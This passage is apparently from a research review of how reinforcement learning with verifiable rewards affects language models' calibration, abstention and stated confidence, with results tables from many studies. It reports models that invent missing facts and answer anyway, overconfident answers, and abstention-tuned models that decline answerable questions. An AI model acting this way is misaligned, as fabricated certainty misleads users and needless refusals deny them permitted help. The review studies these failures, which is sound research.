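GRPO gave the larger gains in accuracy, but supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration, even on tests the models hadn't trained for. The larger models show the same contrast in calibration. With 8 billion parameters, expected calibration error on CommonsenseQA fell from 16.8 to 6.0 after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 14.8 after GRPO.

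GRPO lowered ECE in every case by raising accuracy, so by this measure it didn't make calibration worse. But the mean confidence implied by accuracy plus ECE was already between 97% and 99% before training for all three models on all four tests, and GRPO raised it in 11 of the 12 cases. On the two moderation tests, the smallest model's accuracy and ECE add up to exactly 100%, as they would if it assigned 100% probability to every decision it made. GRPO thus left the models overconfident and removed most of their remaining uncertainty.

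The table's comparison with supervised fine-tuning doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the supervised models gave a label straight after the question, while the GRPO models reasoned first. The difference in calibration could come from the cross-entropy loss, which rewards calibrated probabilities, as it does in pretraining. It could also come from the answer format, since the probabilities of a label given without reasoning must reflect all of the model's uncertainty. The researchers also chose each run's best checkpoint by its test-set results, which makes both methods look better than they are.

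### A final token that copies the reasoning

To find out why GRPO didn't correct the overconfidence, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each training question from the original models. In 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses, depending on the model and dataset, the token stating the decision had a probability above 0.99, whether the decision was right or wrong. They conclude that GRPO had no calibrated responses to reinforce. But more varied probabilities wouldn't have helped much, because an exact-match verifier gives a right answer the same score whether its probability is 0.7 or 0.99.

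Penalties for wrong answers do little to lower the model's confidence once it is high, as Jin and colleagues' derivation shows. The update to a sampled token's raw score is proportional to its advantage times (1 − p), where p is the token's probability. At p = 0.99, a wrong token therefore gets only 1% of the full update for a given advantage. Most of the correction goes to tokens in the reasoning where other tokens were also likely.

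Yaldiz and colleagues, like Damani and colleagues, suspected that the decision token only copies a conclusion from the reasoning. To test this, they replaced a model's reasoning with a passage that the same model had written for another question in the same dataset and that ended in a different label from the one it had just chosen. They then had the model state its decision again.

When the model was given reasoning borrowed from a different question, its answer changed to the label of that reasoning in 92% to 100% of cases, still with a probability close to 1. A model that weighed the evidence again should have been less certain. The probability of the decision token reflects how clearly the reasoning points to a label, but it is almost no guide to whether the reasoning is sound.

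A model can still show uncertainty by reasoning its way to different answers on different attempts. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) write that post-training often collapses a model's answers onto a single dominant one, but the collapse was far from complete in their own experiments. They trained Qwen3-8B with ordinary RLVR and drew three separate responses to each question. On average, 62% of the answers in a set were distinct in a medical diagnosis task, and 59% in a version of HotpotQA with some of the necessary paragraphs removed. That is a little under two different answers per question, so the three responses often disagreed. The main comparison has no separate samples from the untrained model, so we can't tell how much variety RLVR had removed.

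All the models Yaldiz and colleagues tested were overconfident from the start, so their results can't show what GRPO does to a calibrated model. They expect it to harm calibration. If a model gives a label a probability of 0.7 and that label is right 70% of the time, the reward raises the probability when the label is right and lowers it when the label is wrong. The increases outweigh the decreases because always giving the most likely label earns the most reward. The researchers leave testing this to future work.

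### Training the decision token separately

Their remedy still uses GRPO to train the reasoning, but trains the decision token with a cross-entropy loss. The target is full probability on the chosen label if the decision is right, and equal probability on every option if it is wrong. The equal split keeps the token from contradicting the reasoning, which might happen if training only pushed the wrong label's probability towards zero.

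On CommonsenseQA, the smallest model kept its accuracy of 73.7%, and its ECE fell to 16.0, compared with 24.4 under ordinary GRPO. The 4-billion-parameter model also became better calibrated, but its accuracy dropped from 81.8% to 79.2%. On OpenBookQA, the remedy beat both alternatives at 4 and 8 billion parameters, with an ECE below 2 and slightly higher accuracy than GRPO.

The choice of targets limits how well calibrated the token can become, because a model that learned them perfectly would still be somewhat overconfident. If a certain kind of reasoning leads to the right label with probability p and there are K options, the loss is lowest when the model gives that label a probability of p + (1 − p)/K. For p = 0.7, that is 0.76 with five options and 0.85 with two, as in moderation.

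Developers can also correct the probabilities after training. Yaldiz and colleagues used isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from confidence to observed accuracy. They fitted the curve on part of the moderation data, and it cut the smallest GRPO model's ECE from 12.2 to 4.8 on the rest of that data and from 20.2 to 12.8 on XSTest. When they applied isotonic regression after their own training method, the figures fell to 3.4 and 7.2. Such a curve can replace a uniform 99% with a more accurate 88%, but it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones if the model gave them the same probability.

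## Whether models still decline unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who says their dog needs 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. An honest reply asks for the weight or explains that it is missing. No guess at such a question can be rewarded as correct, so if RLVR has taught a model to answer it, the model must have carried the habit over from questions that do have answers.

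### Training on solvable problems

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* on two pretrained models (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B) and two models already tuned to follow instructions (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). They trained each model for 200 steps on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems, mostly from competitions. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which, unlike GRPO, compares a response's reward with a second network's prediction. They also added an instruction to every question telling the model to put "I don't know." in the answer box if it didn't know the answer.

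The researchers then counted refusals on three sets of unanswerable questions. UMWP contains mathematical word problems that people had labelled unanswerable. SelfAware contains factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?" For the third set, SUM, OpenAI's model o3-mini rewrote DeepScaleR problems, and people checked the 246 used in the test. A rewrite could delete a key fact, make it vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something the problem never mentions, or remove the question itself. In one example from o3-mini's instructions, the donation for a 5-kilometre charity run doubles with every kilometre. The rewritten version calls the run just "a race", without giving its length, so nobody can work out the total.

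Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards. Refusals fell for the other models too. After training, nine of the twelve refusal rates (four models on three problem sets) were 2% or lower, and the highest was 16%. But the models had rarely declined before training either, averaging between 0 and 20% over the three sets.

Song and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it had the exact phrase "I don't know." in the answer box, so a model that wrote "cannot be determined" there would have failed the test. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) used a fixed rule that found almost no abstentions in the replies of three families of open models, OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, although these models did abstain, mostly without saying so. Song and colleagues used the same test before and after training, so its strictness alone can't explain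 the drop, but a change in how the models worded their refusals could account for part of it.

The result fits the spillover that Bottman and Oblomkov describe, in which updates on one question change behaviour on similar ones. Every training problem had an answer, so "I don't know" always scored zero. The unanswerable test problems came with the same instruction and looked much like the training problems, so the habit of answering could easily have carried over.

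### Adding unanswerable problems to the training data

Song and colleagues repeated the training after replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions. The program still checked for an exact match, but the correct answer to these problems was "I don't know." That answer earned a reward of 1, and any other earned 0. The table shows refusal rates after ordinary training and after training on the mixture.

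| Model | UMWP: ordinary / mixture | SelfAware: ordinary / mixture | SUM: ordinary / mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% / 81% | 1% / 94% | 1% / 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% / 85% | 9% / 99% | 2% / 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% / 79% | 1% / 70% | 0% / 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% / 4% | 16% / 35% | 0% / 1% |

Three of the models now declined far more often than they had before any training. The smallest model hardly changed on mathematics, and it needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems to reach a refusal rate of about 90%. This is probably because reinforcement learning can reward a refusal only after the model produces one, and this model almost never refused.

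The loss in accuracy depended on the benchmark. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the three Qwen models lost nothing and the Llama model lost three percentage points. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 90% to 85%. The largest losses, between 3 and 10 points, were on the 2023 AMC competition. That test has only 40 problems, so a 10-point loss amounts to four problems, even when averaged over eight runs. Accuracy fell further when a larger share of the training problems was unanswerable. With half of them unanswerable, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from about 55% to 45%.

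Training must have sometimes rewarded the model for refusing problems it could have solved. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of o3-mini's rewrites and judged 87% of them correct, so up to one in eight of the rewarded refusals may have been of this kind.

Song and colleagues take the gains on SelfAware as evidence that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. However, all the answerable questions they tested were mathematical. A model that declined every factual question, including easy ones, would score 100% on SelfAware, and the experiment would not detect the problem.

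Later work gives some reason to worry about this. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) used answerable and unanswerable questions about the video game Minecraft to test three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. All three declined more of the unanswerable questions than their original models did, but also more of the answerable ones. Trust-Align 3B correctly abstained on 89% of the unanswerable questions, up from 36% for its original model, but attempted only 44% of the answerable ones.

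The remedy also worked in a second study with a different algorithm. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train four reasoning models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on a mixture with about 60% unanswerable questions. A plain accuracy reward, which counted a correct abstention as a right answer, raised abstention and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only two points. The grader was a language model, so it could accept many forms of abstention. *Abstain-R1* (2026) adds a reward when the model correctly identifies the missing information.

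### The two findings of AbstentionBench

Song and colleagues trained models on problems that invited a refusal, but the models were never rewarded for refusing. Kirichenko and colleagues tested models that other developers had trained for general use. Their benchmark draws on 20 datasets and includes more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. Some of the unanswerable questions lack necessary context or are unclear. Others rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer.

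A language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judged whether each response was an abstention. Its instructions defined abstention broadly, to include expressing uncertainty, asking for clarification and correcting a false premise. Its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a test sample. The main measure is abstention recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

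The best-known result is that reasoning fine-tuning lowered abstention by 24% on average. It comes from comparing two reasoning models with the models from which developers had made them:

| Model | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| s1.1 32B | 0.43 | 0.80 |

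Recall fell by 20 percentage points in the first pair and 28 in the second, so the 24% is the average drop in percentage points. These drops amount to 30% and 39% of the original abstentions.

This is a large effect, but it isn't direct evidence about verifiers, because developers made both reasoning models by supervised training on written reasoning traces. Such training can also stop a model from abstaining if nearly all the examples end in an answer, as it did in Wei and colleagues' experiment. DeepSeek-R1, which generated the traces for R1 Distill, had learned from verifiable rewards, so R1 Distill may have picked up a tendency to answer that began with verifier training, but we can't determine that from this comparison.

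The test procedure may also have pushed the reasoning models towards answering. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off any reasoning that reached 4,000 tokens and made the model give its final answer. For s1.1, they added the words "Final Answer:" at that point, a cue that the parent model didn't get. When they raised the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy improved, while abstention stayed about the same on GSM8K problems with their context removed and fell on UMWP.

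The benchmark's second finding is directly relevant to RLVR. Kirichenko and colleagues ran the benchmark on all the checkpoints that the Tülu 3 project released, one after each stage of training. The project started from pretrained Llama 3.1 models and applied supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning with DPO, and finally RLVR on mathematics and on instruction-following tasks that a program can check.

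| Stage | 8B: recall / accuracy | 70B: recall / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.50 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.43 / 0.65 | 0.57 / 0.70 |
| After preference tuning | 0.53 / 0.74 | 0.67 / 0.79 |
| After RLVR | 0.51 / 0.75 | 0.66 / 0.79 |

Supervised and preference tuning raised abstention on most types of question. The exception was questions with missing context, where supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced abstention and kept the 8B model's average from rising at that stage. RLVR then lowered average abstention recall by two points in the smaller model and one point in the larger. Both models still finished with higher recall than their pretrained versions.

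The drop is only one or two points, which is weak evidence for what Kirichenko and colleagues call a surprising degradation. Each stage has a single checkpoint at each model size, so the drop could be a chance result of one training run. The judge also misclassifies about one response in eight. The earlier gains are uncertain too, because Tülu 3's training data included examples from CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's 20 datasets. The models had therefore been trained to decline questions much like some of those in the test.

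The drop is far smaller than the near-total loss that Song and colleagues found, perhaps because of several differences between the studies. Song and colleagues invited their models to answer "I don't know." on every training problem, so the models probably used the phrase often enough for the reward to discourage it. Without that invitation, a model is unlikely to decline a solvable problem, and training can't penalise a response the model never gives. Tülu 3's earlier training had also taught it to decline some requests. Finally, the AbstentionBench judge credits many kinds of abstention, while Song and colleagues counted only one phrase.

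Another set of public checkpoints shows no sign of a collapse. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) followed OLMo 3 7B through the same three stages and checked the factual claims in its answers. Preference tuning increased both refusals and the number of supported claims. RLVR then raised the share of claims that were supported. The test used factual questions rather than unanswerable ones, so it is only indirect evidence about abstention.

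### How much comes from imitating reasoning traces

If imitation can remove abstention by itself, studies that compare ordinary models with reasoning models will tend to blame RLVR for too much. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe lost abstention as part of an "RLVR tax", but their own table points mostly to imitation. It gives the number of factual questions that each model left unanswered:

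| Family | Ordinary model | Trained on reasoning traces | Trained with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |

Supervised training on traces alone reduced the number of unanswered questions by more than 90% in both families. The models trained with reinforcement learning left almost the same number unanswered. A question counted as unanswered if the response contained no extractable answer, so some of the apparent abstentions in the ordinary models may have been answers in the wrong format.

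Tu and colleagues also compare DeepSeek-V3, which left 480 questions unanswered, with DeepSeek-R1, which left 81. R1's training combined supervised stages with reinforcement learning, so this comparison can't separate their effects. On the questions both models attempted, R1 was more accurate (34.6% against 27.5%) and had a lower calibration error (0.317 against 0.496). A model can therefore become better calibrated on the questions it attempts while declining far fewer questions.

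Tsvilodub and colleagues compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, including Qwen3, OLMo 3.1 and Phi-4-mini. In the prompt, they warned the models that information might be missing and asked them to abstain if necessary. On average, the ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering. The researchers attribute this to reasoning fine-tuning. However, their measure is the gap between the two skills, which widens when a model gets better at answering, even if it abstains as often as before. One of the reasoning models was also a DeepSeek distillation trained by imitation, so here too the cause could be something other than training against a verifier.

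### Thinking before answering

Some recent models can answer either immediately or after writing out their reasoning ("thinking"). Both modes use the same parameters, so comparing them tests the effect of reasoning on abstention separately from the effect of training.

Thakur and colleagues did this with 13 models. They built their unanswerable questions from features that the Minecraft wiki first documented after 31 March 2025, and checked whether the models might already know the answers. When the models had no documents to consult, thinking significantly lowered the rate of correct abstention in eight of the 13 and significantly raised it in none. The average drop was 14 percentage points. When the models could consult passages from an older version of the wiki, the effect varied from model to model.

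In many cases where models no longer abstained, they denied that the thing in question existed. When asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides, Qwen3 32B with thinking answered zero because the game had no such item. The item does exist, and it provides four. Thakur and colleagues count such a reply as a failure because the model had no way of knowing whether the item existed. The result for thinking changed under a more lenient rule that counted these denials as abstentions. AbstentionBench's judge counts correcting a false premise as abstaining, so the two benchmarks could score the same reply in opposite ways.

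Other studies found effects in both directions. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a study of medical questions, thinking made Qwen models slightly less likely to abstain. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested questions about a robot's surroundings and found small gains in models with about 2 billion parameters but losses in models with 8 to 32 billion. In the psychiatric cases of *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a premature diagnosis in 24.2% of the cases with too little information. A short thinking budget reduced this to 18.9%, but with a longer one it was 23.2%.

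Two studies found clear benefits from reasoning. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) asked models that process images how far a task had progressed, and included cases where the image didn't match the task at all. Thinking helped most of the models recognise these cases. *TRIAGE* (2026) had models divide a limited token budget among problems, some of which were unanswerable. Across ten matched comparisons, extended reasoning raised the average share of unanswerable problems that models left out of their plans from 0.26 to 0.47. Some of those problems came from AbstentionBench, where longer reasoning had tended to hurt. The task may explain the difference, since a model planning which problems to attempt has to consider whether each one is solvable, while a model given a single question may just try to solve it.

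### The effect of inviting an abstention

How often a model declines also depends heavily on whether the prompt warns that some questions may be unanswerable. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports results on MetaMedQA, a multiple-choice medical test that includes 162 questions for which "I don't know or cannot answer" is the correct option. Many of these questions are about an organ that doesn't exist. GPT-4o chose the correct option on 3.7% of them with an ordinary prompt, and on between 44% and 52% with prompts that included such a warning.

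GPT-6 Sol, a much newer model, received no warning and chose the correct option on 8.6% of the questions with reasoning and 4.3% without. These percentages represent about 14 and seven questions, so the apparent benefit of reasoning may be due to chance. The model answered 94.6% of the answerable questions correctly, which suggests that greater medical knowledge did little to make it decline the unanswerable ones.

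Song et al. and Tsvilodub et al. both used prompts that invited abstention. Their models might decline even less often when a user unknowingly leaves out a fact. The controlled training experiments also used models with at most 8 billion parameters and relied heavily on questions edited to be unanswerable. A model might learn to spot signs of the editing without getting better at noticing what is missing from a real question.

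### Models that notice the problem and answer anyway

A model might answer an unanswerable question because it misses the flaw, or because it notices the flaw and answers anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for the second failure in five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They instructed the models to make no extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know." if a problem lacked information. The abstention rate on SUM still ranged from 17% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 54% for Qwen3-14B. Otherwise, the models either invented a missing fact and gave an answer or kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

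Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed attempts at several points and asked for an answer immediately. When a model had run out of tokens, it correctly abstained at one or more of these points in over half of cases. The share was smaller when the model had invented a fact. Because a model might say "I don't know" by chance over many interruptions, they also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and many of the explanations were correct. But this request reveals that the problem is flawed, so a correct explanation doesn't prove that the model had already found the flaw.

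In a second test, which did not give the flaw away, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations whether a problem was answerable. By the end of the reasoning, most of the classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. But they had learned from pairs of original and rewritten problems, so they may have relied partly on signs of the rewriting.

The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models usually mentioned the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning, and Kirichenko and colleagues found doubts in the reasoning that were absent from the final answer. None of these findings comes from comparing the same model before and after RLVR, so they can't show that training against a verifier taught the models to ignore what they had noticed.

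Much of models' failure to abstain seems correctable without new knowledge. Liu and colleagues used their classifiers to monitor the model's reasoning and encouraged it to abstain when the classifiers detected an unanswerable problem. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, abstention on SUM rose from 17% to 61%, while accuracy on the answerable problems fell only from 62% to 61%.

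## Whether stated confidence and hedging words stay honest

A model can indicate that its answer may be wrong by giving a percentage or using a word such as "probably". Studies of stated confidence appear to conflict. After training against an exact-match verifier, one model's stated confidence was almost always near certainty. Yet reasoning models, which get much of their ability from this kind of training, often give more accurate confidence estimates than ordinary models.

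### One model before and after training

Damani and colleagues measured the same model's stated confidence before and after RLVR. They trained one copy of the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, with answers graded by exact string match, and another on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They tested each copy on its own subject and on other datasets, including trivia, science and common-sense questions.

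| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics datasets | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |

On the subjects the models had trained for, ECE fell because accuracy rose. On the six other datasets, the HotpotQA model's accuracy hardly improved, so ECE rose mostly because its average stated confidence went from about 93% to nearly 100%. AUROC fell in every row, but it had already been barely above chance. When asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, the pretrained model gave a wrong name with 95% confidence, and the HotpotQA model gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence.

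The averages combine very different results. On MATH-500, the HotpotQA model's ECE rose by 0.12, but 0.08 of that came from a drop in accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, training raised ECE from 0.00 to 0.09. The pretrained model's 0.00 was largely luck, because it tended to state about 90% confidence whatever the question and was right 89% of the time on this dataset. The same tendency produced an ECE of 0.81 on SimpleQA, where the model was right 13.5% of the time.

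Part of the rise on the other datasets may come from how the researchers asked for confidence. They told the pretrained model to analyse its confidence as it reasoned and then write a number. The trained models reasoned and answered with no mention of confidence, then completed a sentence about confidence that the researchers had started. When the researchers instead told the HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty in detail, its ECE on the six other datasets was 0.39, about the same as the pretrained model's 0.40. Changing the prompt therefore removed the measured harm, although the comparison isn't exact because these instructions were longer than the pretrained model's.

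Calibration barely worsened when Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training with OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, two models already tuned to follow instructions. On the six other datasets, ECE stayed at 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and rose from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B gained less than two points of accuracy, and its ECE rose from 0.34 to 0.36. These results are stronger evidence that RLVR fails to remove overconfidence than that it causes it.

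Stated confidence also stays bunched at a few values. Damani and colleagues found that almost all of their RLVR model's values fell between 90% and 100%, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports similar bunching on programming tasks, with right and wrong answers sharing the same few values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes that the values stay bunched because reinforcement learning can only reward those the model samples, and a model that nearly always claims 90% or more rarely samples lower ones. The bunching persisted even under rewards that scored calibration, so an exact-match verifier, which doesn't score confidence at all, is even less likely to spread the values out.

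### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They told each model to work out an answer, assess its confidence step by step, and choose one of ten grades, from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). The test used 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets and four sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. By their count, the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons.

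Higher accuracy doesn't explain the reasoning models' better calibration. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B were both right about 72% of the time, but their ECEs were 0.129 and 0.042, respectively. The ordinary model chose one of the top two confidence grades for more than 80% of the questions, while the reasoning model used a wider range. On NonambigQA, the other trivia set, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was seven points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart but still had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC.

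The exact count is less reliable than the general pattern. The published results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to the third decimal on all six datasets, which looks like a copying error and puts six of the 36 comparisons in doubt. The count also excludes ECE on the multiple-choice sets, where R1-Distill-Qwen did slightly worse than its counterpart on one set of mathematics questions (0.105 against 0.094). But a separate test, in which the models gave only a verbal grade, has its own figures for Qwen3, and thinking lowered its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079.

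Reasoning seems to help a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones whether it states its confidence as a grade or a bare probability, but how well that confidence matches its accuracy depends on the format. Yoon and colleagues also asked four pairs of models for a bare probability instead of a grade. On NonambigQA, three of the four reasoning models then had a slightly or clearly higher ECE than their ordinary counterparts (0.306 against 0.217 for GLM-Z1). AUROC still favoured the reasoning model in every pair on both trivia sets.

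### What exploring alternatives adds

Yoon and colleagues credit what they call slow thinking, in which a model considers other answers, checks its work and backtracks. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B works out which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. Its confidence in Cleisthenes rises as it lists details of his reforms, dips when it brings up Pericles, and rises again when it rules Pericles out. On both trivia sets, the researchers interrupted models at regular points in their reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' calibration generally improved as they reasoned, but the ordinary models' calibration did not improve consistently.

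To find out which parts of the reasoning mattered, the researchers edited R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning and had the model answer again from the edited version. In one version, GPT-4.1 removed the hedges. In another, it removed everything that didn't directly support the final answer, such as rejected alternatives. In a third, the researchers cut the passage where the model assessed its confidence.

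| Reasoning the model received | TriviaQA: ECE / AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 / 0.782 | 0.195 / 0.749 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 0.063 / 0.763 | 0.187 / 0.718 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 / 0.837 | 0.262 / 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 / 0.734 | 0.341 / 0.728 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 / 0.689 | 0.359 / 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives worsened ECE the most. On TriviaQA, it left the model slightly worse calibrated than with no reasoning. Removing only the hedges made the model more overconfident but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, it then almost always stated either 95% or 65% confidence, and the answers at 95% were mostly right while those at 65% were mostly wrong. A model's stated confidence thus depends partly on the wording of its reasoning. Similarly, Yaldiz and colleagues found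 that the final label copies the reasoning's conclusion.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of the alternatives, because cutting them can also cut hedges. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, where the model works out that the Order of the Elephant is Danish, the version without alternatives has also lost every "I think" and "maybe". On TriviaQA, removing hedges alone raised ECE by 0.067 and removing the alternatives raised it by 0.119, so the hedges could account for more than half of the larger increase.

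Ordinary models can get the same benefit without further training. When the researchers showed three of them examples of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning and asked them to reason similarly, ECE fell and AUROC rose for all three on both trivia sets. GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA. Forcing reasoning models to continue by adding "Wait," at the end of their reasoning gave no reliable further gain, so extra length alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit.

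### Why the two studies disagree

The amount of reasoning probably explains much of the difference. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA model wrote an average of 92 tokens per question, which leaves little room to consider a second answer. Yoon and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens on trivia and 8,192 on harder questions, and their reasoning models regularly explored alternatives. Exact-match training may therefore improve stated confidence indirectly when it leads a model to check its answers, but may not when a short, direct response earns the reward just as well.

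The studies also compare different kinds of training. Damani and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model. Yoon and colleagues mostly compared finished models, whose developers had combined several methods. R1-Distill-Qwen learned by imitating another model's reasoning (distillation), and the two modes of Qwen3 share one set of parameters, so a difference in confidence can't be attributed to a verifier in either case. The ordinary models were instruction-tuned, and any overconfidence from that tuning would make the reasoning models look better by comparison.

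Model size may widen the gap further, since Damani and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models grew with size. The prompts also differed. Three of Yoon and colleagues' reasoning models rarely assessed their own confidence, so the researchers inserted a sentence that made them do it, but this made little difference to calibration, according to the table above.

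A decisive experiment would take one checkpoint whose stated confidence was already informative and train copies of it on the same questions, with and without the verifier's reward. The researchers would ask every copy for its confidence with the same prompt and the same limit on reasoning. They would need several training runs and would report accuracy, average confidence and AUROC as well as ECE. Ma and colleagues compare one model before and after GRPO, but they measure token probabilities instead of the confidence the model states.

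### Reinforcement learning on top of distillation

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Thinking Out Loud*. They tested distilled models with 14 and 32 billion parameters and two models that other developers had made from them by reinforcement learning. DeepCoder-14B was trained on programming and Skywork-OR1-32B on mathematics. The researchers asked every model to state its confidence as a percentage. The table compares each model's ECE with that of the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model of the same size.

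| Test | 14B: ordinary / distilled / with RL | 32B: ordinary / distilled / with RL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.760 / 0.342 / 0.222 | 0.752 / 0.240 / 0.183 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 0.469 / 0.244 / 0.225 | 0.411 / 0.217 / 0.174 |
| SuperGPQA (science) | 0.514 / 0.386 / 0.378 | 0.446 / 0.352 / 0.298 |
| LiveBench (logic puzzles) | 0.540 / 0.265 / 0.222 | 0.472 / 0.152 / 0.074 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.625 / 0.719 / 0.705 | 0.623 / 0.702 / 0.624 |
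| FreshQA (facts) | 0.436 / 0.523 / 0.514 | 0.438 / 0.483 / 0.442 |

Reinforcement learning lowered ECE in all 12 comparisons with the distilled models and raised AUROC in nine. Better accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because on SimpleQA the 32B model's accuracy fell slightly, from 7.3% to 6.8%, while its average stated confidence dropped from about 77% to 69%. The opposite happened to Damani and colleagues' model. The 32B model was still far too confident after training, but less so than before.

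The improvement held up better at 32B than at 14B. When Zeng and colleagues asked for confidence in a second turn, after the answer, DeepCoder-14B had a slightly higher ECE than the distilled model it was trained from on all four reasoning tests. Yoon and colleagues tested the same 32B pair with their graded scale. Reinforcement learning lowered ECE on all four multiple-choice sets but raised it slightly on both trivia sets, from 0.042 to 0.052 on TriviaQA and from 0.195 to 0.219 on NonambigQA.

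Each size has only one trained model, and the developers chose the training data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward. DeepCoder is also an imperfect example of exact matching, since verifiers for programming usually run the code. Zeng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that reinforcement learning encourages reflection, which would fit Yoon and colleagues' edited-reasoning experiment. They did find that stated confidence tended to fall as reasoning got longer, which is appropriate because longer reasoning went with lower accuracy.

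Distillation had a more uneven effect, greatly improving calibration on the reasoning tests but worsening it on the factual ones. Yoon and colleagues had found that it improved factual calibration for the same 32B pair. Some of this conflict comes from which questions the models answered. Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only on attempted questions, and the ordinary 32B model left far more factual questions unanswered than the distilled one. (Their counts are the same ones that Tu and colleagues tabulate, so they add no new evidence about abstention.) On the questions that both models attempted, the gap in ECE was smaller, but the ordinary model was still better calibrated (0.591 against 0.640). The rest of the conflict may come from the percentage format, since the distilled model's advantage on NonambigQA also disappeared when Yoon and colleagues asked for a bare probability.

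### Doubt in the reasoning

Most users don't ask for a percentage, so they have to infer a model's confidence from the wording of its reply. Reasoning models often write "wait" or "maybe" as they work, but the final answer may not express this doubt. Kirichenko and colleagues normally showed their judge only a model's final response. When they added the reasoning, the judge found more expressions of uncertainty, even though the final answers had been definite.

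Some of this extra doubt was misplaced, since the judge also counted more abstentions on answerable questions when the reasoning was included. This was especially true for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. Both models in this analysis had learned by imitation, so the gap between reasoning and answer isn't direct evidence about the effect of training against verifiers.

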